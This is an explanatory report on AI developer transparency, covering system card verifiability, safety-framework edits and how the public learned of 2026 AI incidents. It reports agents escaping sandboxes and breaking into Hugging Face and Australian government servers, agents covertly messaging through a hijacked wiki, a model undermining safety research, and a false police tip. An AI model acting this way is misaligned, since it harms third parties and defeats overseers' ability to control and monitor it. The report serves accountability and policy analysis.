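A company can disclose bad news in a way that makes it easy to miss. The Fable 5 and Mythos 5 card includes a finding from the UK government's AI institute that Mythos 5 was about seven times more likely than older versions to compromise safety research tasks, meaning that it worked against attempts to test it. The CAISS reviewers thought that Anthropic had reported this and other safety regressions quietly, beneath a reassuring headline. Someone who read only the card's summary could have concluded that safety had improved in every area. The reviewers found comparable regressions in OpenAI's documentation for GPT-5.5.

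Even a patient expert often cannot check a system card's claims. Two papers at ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, tried to measure how often. *From Claim to Check*, by Chaudhury, examined 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers. It scored each claim on six fields to see whether an outsider could validate it using only the information released with it. Only 21 percent, or about 13 claims, were directly verifiable. The main problems were ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, and lack of access to what an outsider would need to repeat the test. Even if the claims had been a random sample, a sample of 61 would have a margin of error of about ten percentage points either way.

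Mahule's *From Claims to Compliance* used a larger sample and a different standard. It graded 412 claims about safety, evaluation and alignment on a three-point scale. The claims came from 68 model cards on Hugging Face and 24 reports from HELM, a Stanford benchmarking project.

| Claims | Well supported | In between | Unsubstantiated |
|---|---|---|---|
| All 412 | 38.1% | 41.8% | 20.1% |
| Safety claims only | 26.3% | 45.6% | 28.1% |

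Safety claims, the main reason for publishing a system card, were the least verifiable kind. Hugging Face hosts models from many kinds of developers, so these figures describe AI documentation in general better than they describe the long cards of the leading companies. The gap between 21 and 38 percent also means little, because a developer can support a claim well in writing and still leave outsiders unable to repeat the test.

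*Evaluation Cards* gives some reason to care whether a claim can be verified, even though an unverifiable claim may be true. In its collection of about 100,000 test results, 98.2 percent of model-benchmark pairs had results from only one party. When several organisations had reported the same measure, their results differed by more than the paper's 5 percent threshold about half the time.

Readers also need to know who did the testing and on what terms, because otherwise they cannot tell how rigorous it was. In *Audit Cards*, Staufer, Yang and colleagues (2025) scored 20 evaluation reports from 2023 to 2025 on a scale from 0 to 2. The reports averaged 1.25 for explaining what the testers evaluated, but 0.35 for what access and resources the testers had and 0.15 for how the developer chose and paid them.

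### Changes to safety frameworks

Someone who has already read a framework needs to know only what has changed. Companies announce major revisions. In February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its pledge to pause development if it couldn't meet its safety thresholds, it published a post and gave Time magazine an exclusive. Many people heard about the change, but they heard the company's explanation first. Engadget's *Anthropic weakens its safety pledge in the wake of the Pentagon's pressure* noted that neither the post nor the exclusive mentioned the pressure the US Defense Department was putting on the company at the time.

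An announced revision can still contain a change that most readers miss. When OpenAI published a new version of its framework in April 2025, several experts praised its clearer risk categories. Steven Adler, who used to work on safety at the company, knew the old version well enough to notice that the new one no longer required safety tests of fine-tuned models (models trained further for a particular purpose). He complained that OpenAI was "quietly reducing its safety commitments" (Fortune, 2025).

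Anthropic's safety framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy, sets security levels that become stricter as models become more dangerous. The third level, ASL-3, required Anthropic to protect a model's weights from theft by its own employees, among others. On 14 May 2025 the company added an exception for employees who have access to systems that process the weights. On 22 May it released Claude Opus 4 under ASL-3 protections. The next day an outside safety researcher drew attention to the exception and argued that it could cover a large share of the staff, because the policy did not explain which systems counted.

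Anthropic disclosed the edit on its website, which lists updates to the policy, marks the altered text and explains the reasons. The company described this change as minor. Most of its competitors disclosed less. Anyone who looked at the log could easily compare the old and new text, but this criticism came nine days after the edit and a day after the launch, too late to affect the release. Outsiders also could not determine whether Opus 4 would have met the older standard, which was the more serious question.

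A company may have honest reasons to relax a rule as it learns more about a risk. Critics could test those reasons if the company published the new text for comment before relying on it.

A log helps only with the document it covers. In early 2025 the Midas Project found that Anthropic had removed from its website a set of commitments it made in 2023 under the Biden administration (People of Color in Tech, *Anthropic Quietly Removes Commitments To Tackle AI Bias And Discrimination From Website*, March 2025). Jack Clark, a co-founder, replied that the company still intended to honour them. The summary on Anthropic's voluntary commitments page is now dated 23 July 2026, but readers cannot tell from the date what the company changed.

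Readers can catch silent edits only if someone has kept the old text. The Midas Project lists policy changes and suspected violations on a public dashboard called Watchtower. Open Terms Archive does similar work on the terms and policies of internet platforms. Its *Toward a framework for classifying platform policy update disclosures* (2026) observes that platforms often change their terms and policies with minimal, last-minute or no direct notice. Software can compare two saved copies of a page and flag every altered word, but a person still has to decide which changes matter. The finance paper "Lazy Prices" found that even professional investors miss telling changes in company filings.

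Trackers also compare what a company promised with what it released. In August 2025 xAI published a framework that ruled out deploying any model that lied more than half the time on a test called MASK. A week later it released Grok Code Fast 1, which scored 71.9 percent. Finding this discrepancy required reading both the framework and the test results. According to Gallagher, xAI said the threshold did not apply to a coding model.

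Shortly before California's SB 53 took effect, Anthropic published a separate Frontier Compliance Framework to satisfy the law. Gallagher describes it as much thinner than the company's Responsible Scaling Policy, which remained voluntary. Someone who follows only the better-known scaling policy could miss a change to the commitments that the state can enforce.

### Late and missing cards

Google released Gemini 2.5 Pro in late March 2025 without a model card. On 9 April, Fortune (2025) reported that critics said this broke promises Google had made at the White House in 2023 and at an international summit in 2024. Kevin Bankston, an AI governance expert, told Fortune that the delay and the missing test results suggested that Google had not finished its safety tests. He also offered a milder explanation, that Google might be holding back results until the model left its "preview" stage, although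 people could already use it. Google published a card later in April.

Other companies also released models without cards that year. OpenAI published none for GPT-4.1, saying it was not a frontier model. xAI released Grok 4 in July without one (Nolan, 2025, *Elon Musk released xAI’s Grok 4 without any safety reports*). Campsie and colleagues wrote in September 2026 that Grok 4.6 was the first Grok model with any kind of extensive card. No US law required developers to publish a card in 2025, so critics could appeal only to earlier promises.

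A missing card is harder to notice when a company updates an existing model. On 12 February 2026 Google released a new version of Gemini 3's "Deep Think" mode, which scored 84.6 percent on a reasoning test where Gemini 3 Pro had scored 31.1. Google's framework calls for new evaluations after a material increase in performance, and The Midas Project asked where they were. Google said that the mode ran on Gemini 3 Pro, so the existing evaluations applied, and later added that it had done further safety tests. A week after the update it released Gemini 3.1 Pro with its own card, and Gallagher infers that the new Deep Think had already been running on that model. If so, the public had used a frontier model for seven days before Google published its card.

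The largest known gap in disclosure is in China. China Economic Review's *Chinese AI firms only publish safety test results for 3.6% of models* (2026) reports that the research firm SemiAnalysis reviewed 857 models released by nine leading Chinese companies between 2021 and mid-September 2026. SemiAnalysis could match published safety results to only 31 models, and only nine had results by launch. It found no safety disclosure for 813, though the companies may have tested them privately. The count starts well before system cards became customary, so it might make current practice look somewhat worse than it is.

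Google's documentation has since grown. Its *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) has sections on biological, chemical and nuclear risks, cybersecurity, outside testing and whether the model might deliberately underperform in tests. Public criticism may have contributed, but so may SB 53, a law that by then required a report by the day of deployment.

### Is it enough for a few experts to read them?

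Defenders of posting argue that a few experts can inform everyone else, so most people don't need to read a system card. A researcher might find a problem and a reporter might write about it, and customers and legislators would then learn of it without opening the document. Posting also reaches readers the company would not have thought to notify, including people who need the document years later. Developers may also test more carefully if they expect hostile readers. Some defenders add that a poor card is better than none, and that critics should be hardest on companies that publish nothing, because otherwise the most open companies would attract the most criticism.

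Much of the evidence supports the defenders of publishing. Few notification lists would have included a Norwegian research institute, and its reviewers needed Anthropic's older cards as well as the new one. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz writes analyses of individual cards, often book-length according to Campsie and colleagues, that spare other people much of the work of reading them. The GPT-5.3-Codex dispute followed almost exactly the path that defenders describe.

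However, expert readers mostly choose documents from a few American companies. Reviewing them takes a lot of time. The researcher who criticised Anthropic's May 2025 edit described such criticism as burdensome and had left other concerns unpublished for that reason. Automation could widen the coverage. The pipeline behind *AI Transparency Atlas* scored the documentation of 50 models for less than $3, but it measures whether a topic appears in public documents and cannot establish whether a claim is true.

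Experts also cannot pass on what they cannot check, which by Chaudhury's count is most of what developers claim. Their warnings tend to come after the release, when the company has already relied on any commitment it weakened.

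## How did regulators and the public learn of the AI incidents of 2026?

The public learned of the main incidents from AI developers, from a company that AI agents had hacked, from outside researchers and, in one case, because a newspaper asked about it. No regulator was the first to disclose any incident described here, although the EU's AI Office received at least one formal report. The first public account came after five days in the fastest case and more than four months in the slowest.

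### Hugging Face

In July 2026, agents running on OpenAI models got out of a test environment and broke into Hugging Face's systems to look for answers to the cybersecurity test they were taking.

Hugging Face, the victim, was the first to tell the public. On 16 July, five days after the agents first obtained confidential data from its servers, the company announced that an autonomous AI system had broken in. It did not know whose model was responsible, according to Axios' *OpenAI says Hugging Face breach caused by one of its models* (2026).

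OpenAI's technical report of 26 August gives the company's account day by day. On 17 July, the company contacted Hugging Face as a customer to find out whether the break-in had affected OpenAI's data. On 19 July, a security alert pointed to unusual activity in one of OpenAI's tests. The next day, its staff found Hugging Face credentials among files the agents had stored, and the two companies worked out that they were probably investigating the same incident. OpenAI announced its models' involvement on 21 July.

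OpenAI told the victim on 20 July and the public a day later, eight weeks after the first warning signs. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), an internal team saw agents exchanging messages and reaching the internet without permission in late May. On 27 June a monitoring tool raised an alert, but the on-call staff advised that the test could continue. On 5 July, after an outage, responders discovered that agents had taken control of an internal software service. They shut the service down and fixed some of the weaknesses, but the leaders of the response did not know how much the agents had been communicating. The tests resumed on 7 July, and the agents were back on the internet the next day.

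The warning therefore did not get from the people at OpenAI who had seen something odd to the people who could have stopped the tests. A legal deadline for telling a regulator would not have helped much if it started only when the company understood what had happened. A duty to report near misses might have helped, because agents took over an internal system on 5 July, six days before they reached Hugging Face's data, and that would have been a good candidate for a report.

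OpenAI did notify one outsider promptly. On 6 July it told JFrog, the maker of the compromised software, about a flaw that the agents had used. Software companies have an established practice for such notices, but there was no similar practice for warning other organisations that agents were getting out of their tests.

It also took weeks for the public to learn the details. On 28 July, Hugging Face published a 23-page report, while OpenAI added seven bullet points to its original post (Fortune, 2026). There, OpenAI (2026) disclosed that the agents had also used accounts on four other services during the incident, and said it would keep notifying the owners of affected services directly. OpenAI published its full report 36 days after its first announcement.

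OpenAI also let outsiders investigate. Two staff members of METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, and a contractor from Redwood Research, an AI safety organisation, spent a total of six days at OpenAI's offices. Their report, METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), came out on the same day as OpenAI's. According to the Washington Examiner's *Roughly 700 OpenAI agents attacked Hugging Face in hacking incident* (2026), they found that roughly 700 agents had directly attacked Hugging Face, whereas earlier accounts had suggested one or two. The public had known about the incident for five weeks but had badly underestimated its size.

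METR's report is better evidence than a company's own account, but OpenAI decided whether to give the investigators access and could redact what they wrote. METR stated that the redactions removed nothing important to its conclusions, except where the report noted otherwise. GovAI says that such voluntary investigations identified concrete lessons, but that their limited scope left important questions open.

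It is unclear when OpenAI notified the AI Office of the breach. The company has signed the EU's Code of Practice, which sets a five-day limit for reporting serious cybersecurity breaches. If that limit applied and the five days started on 20 July, the first report was due by 25 July.

OpenAI was not required to report the breach to California, its home state. State officials said it fell below the reporting threshold in SB 53, the state's AI law. KQED's *How OpenAI's Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reached the same conclusion. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53, told Mission Local that his earlier bill, SB 1047, would have covered the breach. The governor vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. OpenAI's leaders opposed that bill at the time, but since the breach they have called for a stronger SB 53.

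### RubyGems and the German wiki

On 11 September 2026, independent security researchers reported that OpenAI's agents had targeted RubyGems, an online registry from which programmers download software packages, and had tried to exploit a security flaw. The researchers said this happened in May, more than three months earlier. OpenAI replied that the agents had used the registry for harmless tasks and to retrieve public information, and that it could not confirm the researchers' other claims.

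The AI Office knew about this incident without having received a formal report. Euractiv suggests that OpenAI may be reading the EU duty narrowly and reporting only its most serious incidents. That is plausible, but the company may also have believed there was nothing to report, since even by the researchers' account the attempted attack did no known damage.

Researchers also revealed that OpenAI's agents had taken over a dormant German-language wiki in the spring and used it to pass messages to one another, writing roughly 18,000 posts over two months. OpenAI confirmed the incident on 5 September, and Reuters found that the company's leadership had known about it for weeks.

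Press accounts conflict on whether OpenAI formally told the EU about the incident. The Next Web's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki*, citing Reuters, says that Commission spokesperson Thomas Regnier confirmed a report had arrived but would not say when OpenAI sent it. Euractiv wrote on 18 September that OpenAI had not reported the incident. Because the AI Office does not publish the reports, outsiders cannot easily tell which account is right. A public log giving only the date and subject of each report would settle the question without revealing anything sensitive.

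### Google's Gemini

On 18 September, Google said that a Gemini model had entered the systems of three real companies during a cybersecurity test, misidentifying them as part of the exercise (Soares, 2026, *Europe Says Its AI Rules Are Enough*). An outside lab ran the test. Fischer and Presta report that Google waited nearly two months to tell the public and did so only when the Wall Street Journal asked for comment.

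OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face breach two months before Google's announcement. Google kept quiet while its competitors were publishing accounts of similar incidents and officials were discussing them. Its statement was voluntary in that no law clearly required it, but a reporter's inquiry prompted it. Without that inquiry, Google might have published its own account later or not at all.

### Anthropic

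Anthropic disclosed that a Claude model had reached the internet during testing and gained unauthorised access to three outside organisations. The news was public by 31 July, when European Commission officials responded that developers should have tools to monitor their systems for security risks (Asharq Al-Awsat's *EU Says Necessary to Monitor High Risk AI Systems*, 2026). Anthropic later published a longer report on the incidents.

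In October Anthropic disclosed another group of incidents. Hoefer (2026), in *The Incident Report Is Becoming a Building Block of AI Governance*, describes one in which a model was supposed to practise on a copy of a US government form but submitted the real one. Between May and August it filed 20 incomplete visa applications on a State Department website. The department processed none of them and said nobody had compromised its systems. Anthropic itself reported the episode to the government, but the public didn't hear of it until more than four months after the first application.

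The same disclosure covered a false tip that Claude Haiku 4.5 submitted in July to a Philadelphia police website about unsolved murders. The tip ended up in spam. Fortune, in *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip*, and The Business Times reported in October 2026 that police called the two-month delay in detecting and reporting the tip "unacceptable".

The police had the tip all along, but apparently could not tell that an AI model had written it. Only Anthropic could easily connect the tip to its own test, and it first had to notice the tip. Noticing sooner would have required better monitoring or a label identifying the source of an agent's messages.

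As far as outsiders can judge, Anthropic has the best record of the three companies on volunteering information, but this also makes its incidents easier to count.

### Did EU law require OpenAI to report the Hugging Face breach?

Lawyers disagree about whether the breach was a "serious incident" that OpenAI had to report. OpenAI's report does not settle the question, since a company may report as a precaution. As act legal notes, the Commission has said that reporting an incident is not an admission of wrongdoing.

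One objection is that the breach caused none of the harms listed in the Act's definition. The agents did not kill or injure anyone, and Fischer and Presta add that the attack did not disrupt critical infrastructure, infringe fundamental rights or seriously harm property. However, under the Commission's guidance, serious incidents include cybersecurity breaches, and the Code sets a deadline for reporting them. The guidance isn't binding and the Code is voluntary, but OpenAI signed the Code. Its agents gained administrator-level access to parts of Hugging Face's production systems and downloaded four private code repositories. As a signatory, OpenAI would find it hard to argue that this was not a serious breach.

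Another objection relies on the Act's exemption for research. OpenAI's and Anthropic's agents both escaped during tests, so some lawyers say the Act doesn't cover the incidents, according to *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026). People familiar with the Commission's thinking told Bloomberg that the incidents could still count as a failure to assess risks during internal research. The exemption also makes less sense when a test affects a company that never agreed to take part.

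A related argument is that the duty to report begins only when a developer puts a model on the market. OpenAI says the model mainly responsible was an internal research prototype that it never meant to release. However, *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* (Andrš, 2026) argues that unreleased models may still fall under the Act. GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI did not describe as a pre-release model, was also involved. Agents running on it reproduced one of the attacks and copied private test data into a public dataset.

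Fischer and Presta say that the definition arguably would not cover the attack. They cite an article in the legal publication Lawfare by Bastians and Herbosch, who conclude the opposite.

The case for a duty to report seems stronger here, mostly because OpenAI signed the Code and the breach was extensive. If either fact were different, the duty would be much less certain. A developer that hadn't signed the Code could dispute the harm, and a signatory whose unreleased model escaped without breaking into anything might not have to report it. The German wiki incident is close to the second case, because the agents stole nothing and nobody has shown measurable harm.

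### How authorities demanded more

The AI Office's first requests, in late August, covered cybersecurity, safety and copyright, and Virkkunen did not say which developers received them (Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité*).

*EU 'currently assessing' OpenAI and Anthropic replies as probes loom* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that in October the European Commission sent both companies requests about the summer's breaches. Inside IT's *EU will von OpenAI und Anthropic Klarheit über KI-Risiken* (2026) covered the requests on 12 October, so they came 10 to 12 weeks after OpenAI's public disclosure. Both companies had already volunteered documents, but the AI Office judged them insufficient, according to Constantin, who cites Euronews.

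The questions suggest what the voluntary documents lacked. The Commission asked how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU, and how the companies had changed their risk assessments and security in response (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). It also asked about reports that new frontier models are becoming harder to monitor. Since the Commission had to ask how many incidents had occurred, it was evidently not getting a complete set of reports.

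Several news outlets described these requests as an investigation. Euronews' *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (2026) said the EU was investigating both companies, and Fischer and Presta wrote that the AI Office had opened an investigation into the Hugging Face breach. But in December a Commission spokesperson told Bloomberg that the Commission had "only sent requests for information" and was still assessing the replies.

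A company that receives a request for information from the European Commission must answer it and can be fined if its answer is incomplete, but the request is not a formal accusation of breaking the law. A formal investigation examines a suspected breach and can lead to a fine for the breach itself. The Commission had not opened a formal investigation of OpenAI or Anthropic by 4 December, when Bloomberg reported that it was preparing to formally investigate both companies and could start that month or in January.

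In an open letter that Uuk summarises, The Future Society and other groups urged EU leaders to follow the Commission's requests for information with model evaluations and, if necessary, fines or removal from the market. They also asked for the capacity to verify what companies say, because the strictest duties depend on the companies' own declarations. Requests for information do not solve this problem, because the companies write the answers.

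The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed in mid-October that it had subpoenaed Anthropic and OpenAI. CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026) that the FTC wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month, the FTC demanded testimony from Anthropic executives, according to Axios' *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

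Unlike the EU requests, the subpoenas were part of an existing investigation, which the FTC had begun that summer, into possible unfair or deceptive treatment of consumers. The FTC may therefore obtain a detailed record of the incidents without deciding whether the companies should have reported them sooner, and it has no obligation to share that record with the organisations the agents broke into.

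After Anthropic's October disclosure, the White House tried to get earlier notice of incidents. Its new Super Intelligence Force said that developers must immediately disclose incidents involving their models, but there was no settled channel for doing so. A few days later, Hoefer reports, the task force put Emil Michael, a senior defence official, in charge of designing a process. Federal agencies also published voluntary practices for responding to incidents during training.

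### The routes compared

The times in the table run from the event to the first public account, unless the entry says otherwise.

| Incident | Who knew first | Direct notices | How the public learned | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hugging Face, July | Hugging Face detected the break-in; an OpenAI team had seen warning signs in May | Hugging Face on 20 July; EU AI Office, date unclear | Hugging Face's announcement, then OpenAI's | 5 days; 10 days until OpenAI named its models |
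| RubyGems, May | Unclear | No formal EU report by 18 September | Independent researchers | More than 3 months |
| German wiki, spring | Outside researchers | Accounts of an EU report conflict | Independent researchers | Unclear; OpenAI confirmed it on 5 September |
| Gemini and three companies, summer | Google or the outside lab | Unclear | Google, after a Wall Street Journal inquiry | Nearly 2 months |
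| Claude and three organisations, summer | Unclear | Unclear | Anthropic | Unclear; public by 31 July |
| State Department forms, May to August | Anthropic, as far as is known | US government | Anthropic | More than 4 months from the earliest form |
| Philadelphia police tip, July | Anthropic, as far as is known | Philadelphia police, after about 2 months | Anthropic | More than 2 months |

The table largely supports GovAI's finding that the public learned of incidents from companies' own disclosures, victims, researchers and government evaluators. Developers were the public's first source for four of the seven incidents, researchers for two and a victim for one. Government evaluators were not the first source for any of the seven, though GovAI's finding also covers other incidents. Anthropic's October disclosures, which came after GovAI published its brief on 18 September, followed the same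 pattern.

Some of these disclosures were more voluntary than others. OpenAI named its models five days after Hugging Face went public, and it confirmed the wiki incident after researchers found it. Google answered a newspaper's questions. Only Anthropic seems to have made its disclosures without an outsider publishing or asking first.

The sample is also small, with seven incidents from three companies, and it includes only incidents that someone eventually made public. The table would be missing any incident that a developer reported to the AI Office in confidence and nobody leaked. The cases are therefore good evidence that official reporting did not inform the public in 2026, but weaker evidence about how much regulators knew.

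## Why did OpenAI's emailed notice take nine days to reach the Australian prime minister's office?

OpenAI sent the notice to a public inbox that staff checked once a day, and described the break-in as a "security vulnerability". Services Australia, the agency that runs the public health insurer Medicare, first saw the email about 36 hours after it arrived. Its staff confirmed the flaw four days later, and the prime minister's office learned of it roughly four days after that. Most of the total delay came before the email, which OpenAI sent 84 days after the break-in and at least 29 days after learning of it.

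### The break-in

In June 2026 OpenAI was training and testing an experimental model that it did not intend to release and that lacked the full safeguards of its public products. One of the model's tasks was to find how much the government spends per person on medicines for skin conditions in the state of Victoria. According to a company statement quoted in *OpenAI promises to do better after Australian breaches* (Gibson, 2026), the model had trouble finding the figure and took actions that nobody had authorised.

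The agent first tried and failed to get non-public data from the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare, a federal statistics body. At about 4 or 5 a.m. on 19 June in Canberra (still 18 June in the United States), it turned to the Medicare Statistics Reporting Service, a website with overall figures on health spending. It found a way to run commands on the site's server, retrieved internal files, login credentials and statistics, and left some of its own files there.

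OpenAI found no evidence that the agent had seen anyone's medical records. Deputy Prime Minister Richard Marles called the information the agent accessed "not particularly sensitive", according to ABC News' *OpenAI's breach of Australian health department website prompts rebuke from Albanese* (2026).

Almost 100 pages of emails and text messages show much of what happened next. Katy Gallagher, the minister for government services, tabled them in parliament on 23 November at a senator's request, and Information Age compiled a timeline from them.

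### Where the time went

| Interval | Dates | Days | What could have shortened it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Break-in to OpenAI's internal record | 18 June to 12 August | At most 55 | Better monitoring of agents |
| Internal record to email | 12 August to 10 September | At least 29 | A legal deadline, or a company rule to notify early |
| Email to first reading | 10 to 11 September | 1 (35½ hours) | A channel with staff always on duty |
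| First reading to confirmed flaw | 11 to 15 September | 4 | A clearer notice, or weekend work |
| Confirmed flaw to prime minister's office | 15 to 19 September | 4 | A rule on whom to tell, or copies to other offices |
| Prime minister's office to public statement | 19 to 24 September | 5 | A government decision to speak sooner |

These intervals add up to 98 days, 84 before the email and 14 after it. In Canberra dates, the first interval and the total are each a day shorter. The first two intervals are limits because the documents show only that OpenAI had recorded the incident by 12 August, and it may have spotted the break-in earlier.

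Only faster detection could have shortened the first 55 days, because a better inbox or a legal deadline counted from discovery would have helped only after OpenAI found the break-in. OpenAI found it only because its agents' attack on Hugging Face in July prompted the company to review billions of training and test runs. Smalley and Greig (2026) report in *OpenAI apologizes for agents breaching Australian government websites without authorization* that the company has since told the public its current monitoring would have caught the activity and alerted staff to review it urgently. That is the company's own assessment, made after it knew what to look for.

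The Australian government did not detect the break-in either. It found out from OpenAI's email, which was late and badly addressed. At a parliamentary hearing in October, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, agreed that the break-in might never have come to light without the email, according to Information Age's *OpenAI grilled over rogue agents by Australian inquiry* (2026).

A legal deadline could have helped most during the next 29 days, when OpenAI knew about the break-in but had not told the victim. Under a 72-hour limit like New York's, counted from 12 August, the notice would have been due on 15 August, 26 days before OpenAI sent it. Under California's 15-day limit, it would have been due on 27 August, two weeks before OpenAI sent it. However, this break-in would not have met either state's definition of a reportable incident. To help in a case like this, a law would need to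 cover more kinds of incident and require the developer to tell the victim.

Those 29 days were also the riskiest part of the delay, because the flaw the agent had used was still there and anyone else who found it could have used it. No one is known to have done so.

### The nine days

Checking the inbox once a day probably delayed the team by more than the 36 hours that the email went unread. The email arrived at 2.42 a.m. on a Thursday, and the cybersecurity team saw it at 2.12 p.m. on Friday. The team started sorting through it that afternoon but did not begin testing whether the flaw was real until Monday. By Tuesday, 15 September, it had confirmed the flaw with help from specialists who test systems by attacking them. If the team had read the email on Thursday morning and worked at the same pace, it could have confirmed the flaw on Friday, four days sooner.

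According to Bot Mutiny's *OpenAI's agent got into a Medicare portal in June* (2026), which cites the Guardian, Services Australia told the Australian Signals Directorate, the national cyber intelligence agency, on 15 September. The prime minister's office, the National Cyber Security Coordinator, the National Office of Cyber Security and the country's AI Safety Institute did not hear until four days later, nine days after the email. A better inbox would not have shortened those four days, but either Services Australia or the directorate could have told them sooner. If OpenAI had copied the email to the coordinator, it would not have had to rely on either agency to pass on the news.

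Services Australia was also slow to ask questions. OpenAI had offered by email to brief the agency's security staff, but the agency did not contact the company for details until 22 September, a week after confirming the flaw. Gallagher said the government was not confident it knew what the agent had done until officials held a technical briefing with OpenAI that day. They could probably have had the briefing, and understood better how serious the matter was, a week earlier.

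Still, the staff had good reason to check before raising an alarm. Gallagher told reporters that the inbox sometimes gets a number of notifications and that many are hoaxes (Gulf News, *Australia PM calls OpenAI health website breach ‘obviously unacceptable’*, 2026). A message from a stranger about an AI model running commands on a government server could easily have looked like another hoax. The agency also started fixing the flaw while still investigating, so the people who most needed to act on it were doing so before the prime minister's office knew.

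### What the email told its readers

The email had five paragraphs. It named the affected Medicare statistics page and came from "OpenAI Security Team", with no individual's name in the sign-off. *Here's the Email You Get When an OpenAI Model Hacks Your Organization* (Landymore, 2026) quotes its opening as "We are notifying you of a security vulnerability identified during our review". The email then said that an OpenAI model had found a way to make the server carry out instructions without a password. The model had used this to read parts of internal files, list other files and create a small test file. OpenAI recommended that the agency investigate the vulnerability and consider how to prevent it.

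A security specialist who read the whole message could have worked out that an outsider had already broken in, but the label "vulnerability" suggested something more routine. Organisations receive reports of vulnerabilities, or weaknesses that someone could use, from researchers and hobbyists all the time, and it makes sense to test such a report before bothering senior people. After an intrusion, the victim needs to find out quickly what the intruder did.

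The agency seems to have adopted OpenAI's label. On 14 September Garrett McDonald, the agency's chief information security officer, gave other technology executives an early warning about "a potential vulnerability". Someone outside the security team would not have known from that phrase that an AI agent had already been inside the system.

A subject line such as "Unauthorised access to a Medicare server by an OpenAI model", or an opening sentence with the date of the break-in, would have made the urgency much clearer. A named contact with a phone number would have made it easier to check that the message was genuine, which matters for an inbox that receives many hoaxes. OpenAI could also have asked for confirmation of receipt and phoned if none came. According to Prime Minister Anthony Albanese, the email was the only notice the company gave.

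OpenAI had at least one better opportunity to tell the government. Bot Mutiny reports that Marles met OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, earlier in September and said Altman did not mention the break-in. It is unclear whether Altman knew about it then.

The email was also wrong or out of date about credentials. OpenAI wrote that its review had found no evidence that the model accessed any, but the statement it published less than three weeks later listed credentials among the things the model had retrieved. The company may have learned this after sending the email. Stolen credentials can let an intruder into other systems, so the email made the incident seem less urgent than it was.

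### The complaint and OpenAI's defence

Albanese announced the break-in from New York on 24 September, Canberra time, after speaking to Altman. He complained that OpenAI had taken "way too long" and had then written only to a public mailbox. His first complaint is stronger, since OpenAI had known about the break-in for at least four weeks before it wrote. The mailbox was at least one that the agency had set up for security tips from the public. It would have been a sensible place to report an ordinary software flaw, but it was a poor one for reporting that OpenAI's own model had broken into a government server.

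OpenAI said it waited because it wanted to give the government a full account and needed time to investigate. A hasty notice can contain errors or cause needless alarm, and OpenAI had a lot of data to search. By early October it was spending more than $500,000 a day reviewing about 50 petabytes for similar incidents. But Services Australia needed to know only which page was affected and how the model had got in to fix the vulnerability. Despite the wait, OpenAI's email did not report the stolen credentials.

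The company had also shown in July that it could move faster, when it took only a day to warn the software maker JFrog.

OpenAI notified the affected agencies on different dates. According to *OpenAI apologises to Australia and names four agencies its models accessed* (Stanciuc, 2026), OpenAI notified the Victorian health department on the same day as Services Australia. It told a crime statistics bureau in New South Wales on 18 September and the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare on 24 September, the day of Albanese's announcement. OpenAI considered the institute's case too minor to meet its own standard for disclosure, because the data its agents obtained there appeared to be public. However, the agents had also tried to get past the institute's access controls, and one of them broke into the Medicare portal soon afterwards. A rule that covered near misses would have given the institute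 a claim to a much earlier warning.

2GB's *'Why now?'* (2026) reports that Andrew Hastie, an opposition spokesman, accused the government of lacking transparency. The prime minister's office knew about the break-in about five days before the public did. Some of that delay is easy to defend, because officials did not get their technical briefing until 22 September and it would have been unwise to disclose a vulnerability before fixing it. But the tabled messages also show staff worrying that OpenAI might announce the break-in before the government was ready, so they were thinking about publicity as well as security.

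### What OpenAI promised, and what the law may require

OpenAI apologised for the unauthorised access and for its handling of the response in *How we will do better for Australia* (2026), dated 28 September. It conceded it should have shared early findings sooner and kept the agencies updated. Kwon repeated the apology at the hearing in Sydney on 6 October and said the company had learned that "it is better to inform even with partial information".

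He said that OpenAI would now notify affected parties immediately, send them regular updates, and make sure that several parts of a government heard about an incident. Immediate notification in August would have saved most of the 29 days, and telling several parts of the government could have saved much of the nine days the email took to reach the prime minister's office. To prevent new incidents, the company has cut off live internet access in the research environments involved and now gives models stored copies of web pages. It is also checking its agents' tests back to November 2025, according to *OpenAI contrite at Australian inquiry on breaches but avoids full public glare* (Pearlman, 2026).

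These commitments are voluntary, and the company can change them. The Australian government is considering mandatory reporting of AI-related cybersecurity incidents and plans to introduce AI safety legislation in 2027. OpenAI is setting up a taskforce of local experts from outside the company, which is due to propose better reporting rules by the end of 2026. Both OpenAI and Anthropic told the inquiry they would welcome a reporting requirement.

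Dave Orr, Anthropic's head of safeguards, said his company would have told the government about such a breach "within a matter of days or sooner". Anthropic may act that quickly once it knows about a breach, but a victim also has to wait for the company to notice, as the Philadelphia police did with Claude's false tip.

One email to one agency is too little evidence to tell how often notices like this are delayed. By October, OpenAI had told more than 100 organisations around the world about incidents involving its agents, so it could help answer the question by publishing how long each took to reply.

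## How does securities law get information to investors?

US securities law requires companies with publicly traded shares to file their news in one public database. Professional investors, data firms and journalists read the filings and pass on what they think matters. The law seldom requires companies to send anything to each shareholder. News of major events reaches professional investors quickly this way, but few people open the documents when they come out, and investors can overlook bad news in them for months.

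### What companies must file

The Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US securities markets, requires public companies to file an annual report on Form 10-K and quarterly reports on Form 10-Q. When certain events happen between those reports, companies must also file a Form 8-K, generally within four business days. *Governing AI Through SEC Disclosure* (Strauss, O'Reilly and colleagues, 2025), a policy brief for the Social Science Research Council, compares the 8-K to a breaking news bulletin.

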